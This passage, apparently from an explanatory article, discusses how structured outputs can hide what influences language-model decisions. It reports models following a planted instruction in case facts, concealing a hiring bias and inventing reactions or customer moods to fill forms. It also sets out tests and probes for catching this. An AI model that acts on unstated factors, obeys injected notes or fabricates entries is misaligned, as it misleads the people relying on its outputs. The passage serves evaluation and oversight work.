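Prose sometimes reveals an influence that nobody asked about. In the hiring task, an applicant's ability to speak Spanish affected all seven models' decisions. Six models cited it often enough in their reasoning that Arcuschin and colleagues didn't count it as hidden. The seventh, QwQ-32B, favoured Spanish speakers by 4 percentage points and usually didn't mention it. A hiring form without a field for languages could have hidden the influence in all seven.

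An instruction can also affect an answer without appearing in the structure. Sadhu and colleagues added a fake "registry note" to the facts of human rights cases, telling the model to find a violation. Five models did so in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but half of the cases were real violations. The note's effect is clearer from how often a model's verdict differed from the one it gave without the note, which was in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases. A form listing the article, the relevant facts and the verdict could be filled in completely and correctly without mentioning the note.

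A form can also hide doubt. In *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), 13 models had to describe the public reaction to a social media post. They could see the number of likes and replies, but not the text of the replies. The table shows how often some of the models invented a reaction, in most cases across 40 trials.

| Model | In prose | In JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | In JSON without that option |
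|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 clearly detected that it had no evidence, and invented a reaction only when the form left no room for an honest answer. Haiku invented nothing because it refused to fill in the form, and Opus usually refused too. Usman concludes that the form itself causes invention, but this explains much less about Sonnet and most of the open models, which invented a reaction nearly every time in prose too.

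The type of field can affect whether a model invents an entry. In a second test, about customer calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 cases because it had to choose from a fixed list. It never invented a quotation, because that field accepted free text and so let it write that no quote was available.

Usman also tested five open models with constrained decoding, which guaranteed that the option for missing evidence was available. In 203 outputs, the models never used it in the three fields where it would have prevented an invented reaction, but they used it 12 times in a less important field about how controversial the post was.

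A fixed form doesn't necessarily change how strongly a hidden factor affects the decision. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), eight models approved or denied requests that sometimes came with an emotional story. The story shifted decisions by −0.5% with JSON and −0.8% with free text, neither distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the form didn't introduce a bias, but neither format showed enough bias to test whether a form can remove one.

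### How to test for each problem

The film question with its two conflicting sources can show what different tests would reveal.

| Test | What the tester does | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order | Asks for the answer before the triples in one run and after them in another | The answer is always Portugal, even when the model hasn't written any triples yet |
| Change the input | Adds a remark that a film professor thinks the answer is Portugal | The graph switches from Velsund to Lisbon and doesn't mention the professor |
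| Withhold part of the input | Asks a fresh call to list every fact about Oskeling without showing it the question | The list has two birthplaces, but the original graph had one |
| Repeat the extraction | Has the model write the graph ten times, then tries a different model | Some graphs lead to Norway and others to Portugal |

Asking for the answer before the triples, instead of after, is the easiest test but the weakest. On an easy question, a careful model will give the same answer in either order, and a reasoning model can work everything out before it writes either one. A matching answer shows only that the model didn't need to write the triples first.

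Changing the input is the best way to find a reason the structure has no field for, because the tester doesn't rely on the model to report it. But detecting a bias of 3 to 5 percentage points takes hundreds of input pairs, and someone has to think of the right detail to change. Arcuschin and colleagues partly automated that choice by having another model read 30 sample applications for each task and suggest details that might matter.

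Withholding the question while the model lists facts makes it much harder for the model to choose facts that suit an answer, but the list is longer and mostly irrelevant. A tester can check for leakage by giving a fresh call only the triples, not the source, and then shuffling or rewording them without changing their meaning. If the answer changes, something other than the stated facts is affecting it, although this could just be a general sensitivity to order.

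Repeating the extraction can reveal a choice that isn't visible in a single graph. But if all ten graphs agree, the model may be making the same choice every time, and a second model may tend to make that choice too.

When a test turns up two birthplaces, the decision rule must handle both. C could return "sources disagree" whenever a person has more than one birthplace, so that the auditor sees the conflict instead of it disappearing when the model picks its triples. An overseer with access to the model's activations may also be able to use probes. *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) trains probes to predict, before a model writes any reasoning, whether it is about to rationalise an answer that someone has hinted at.
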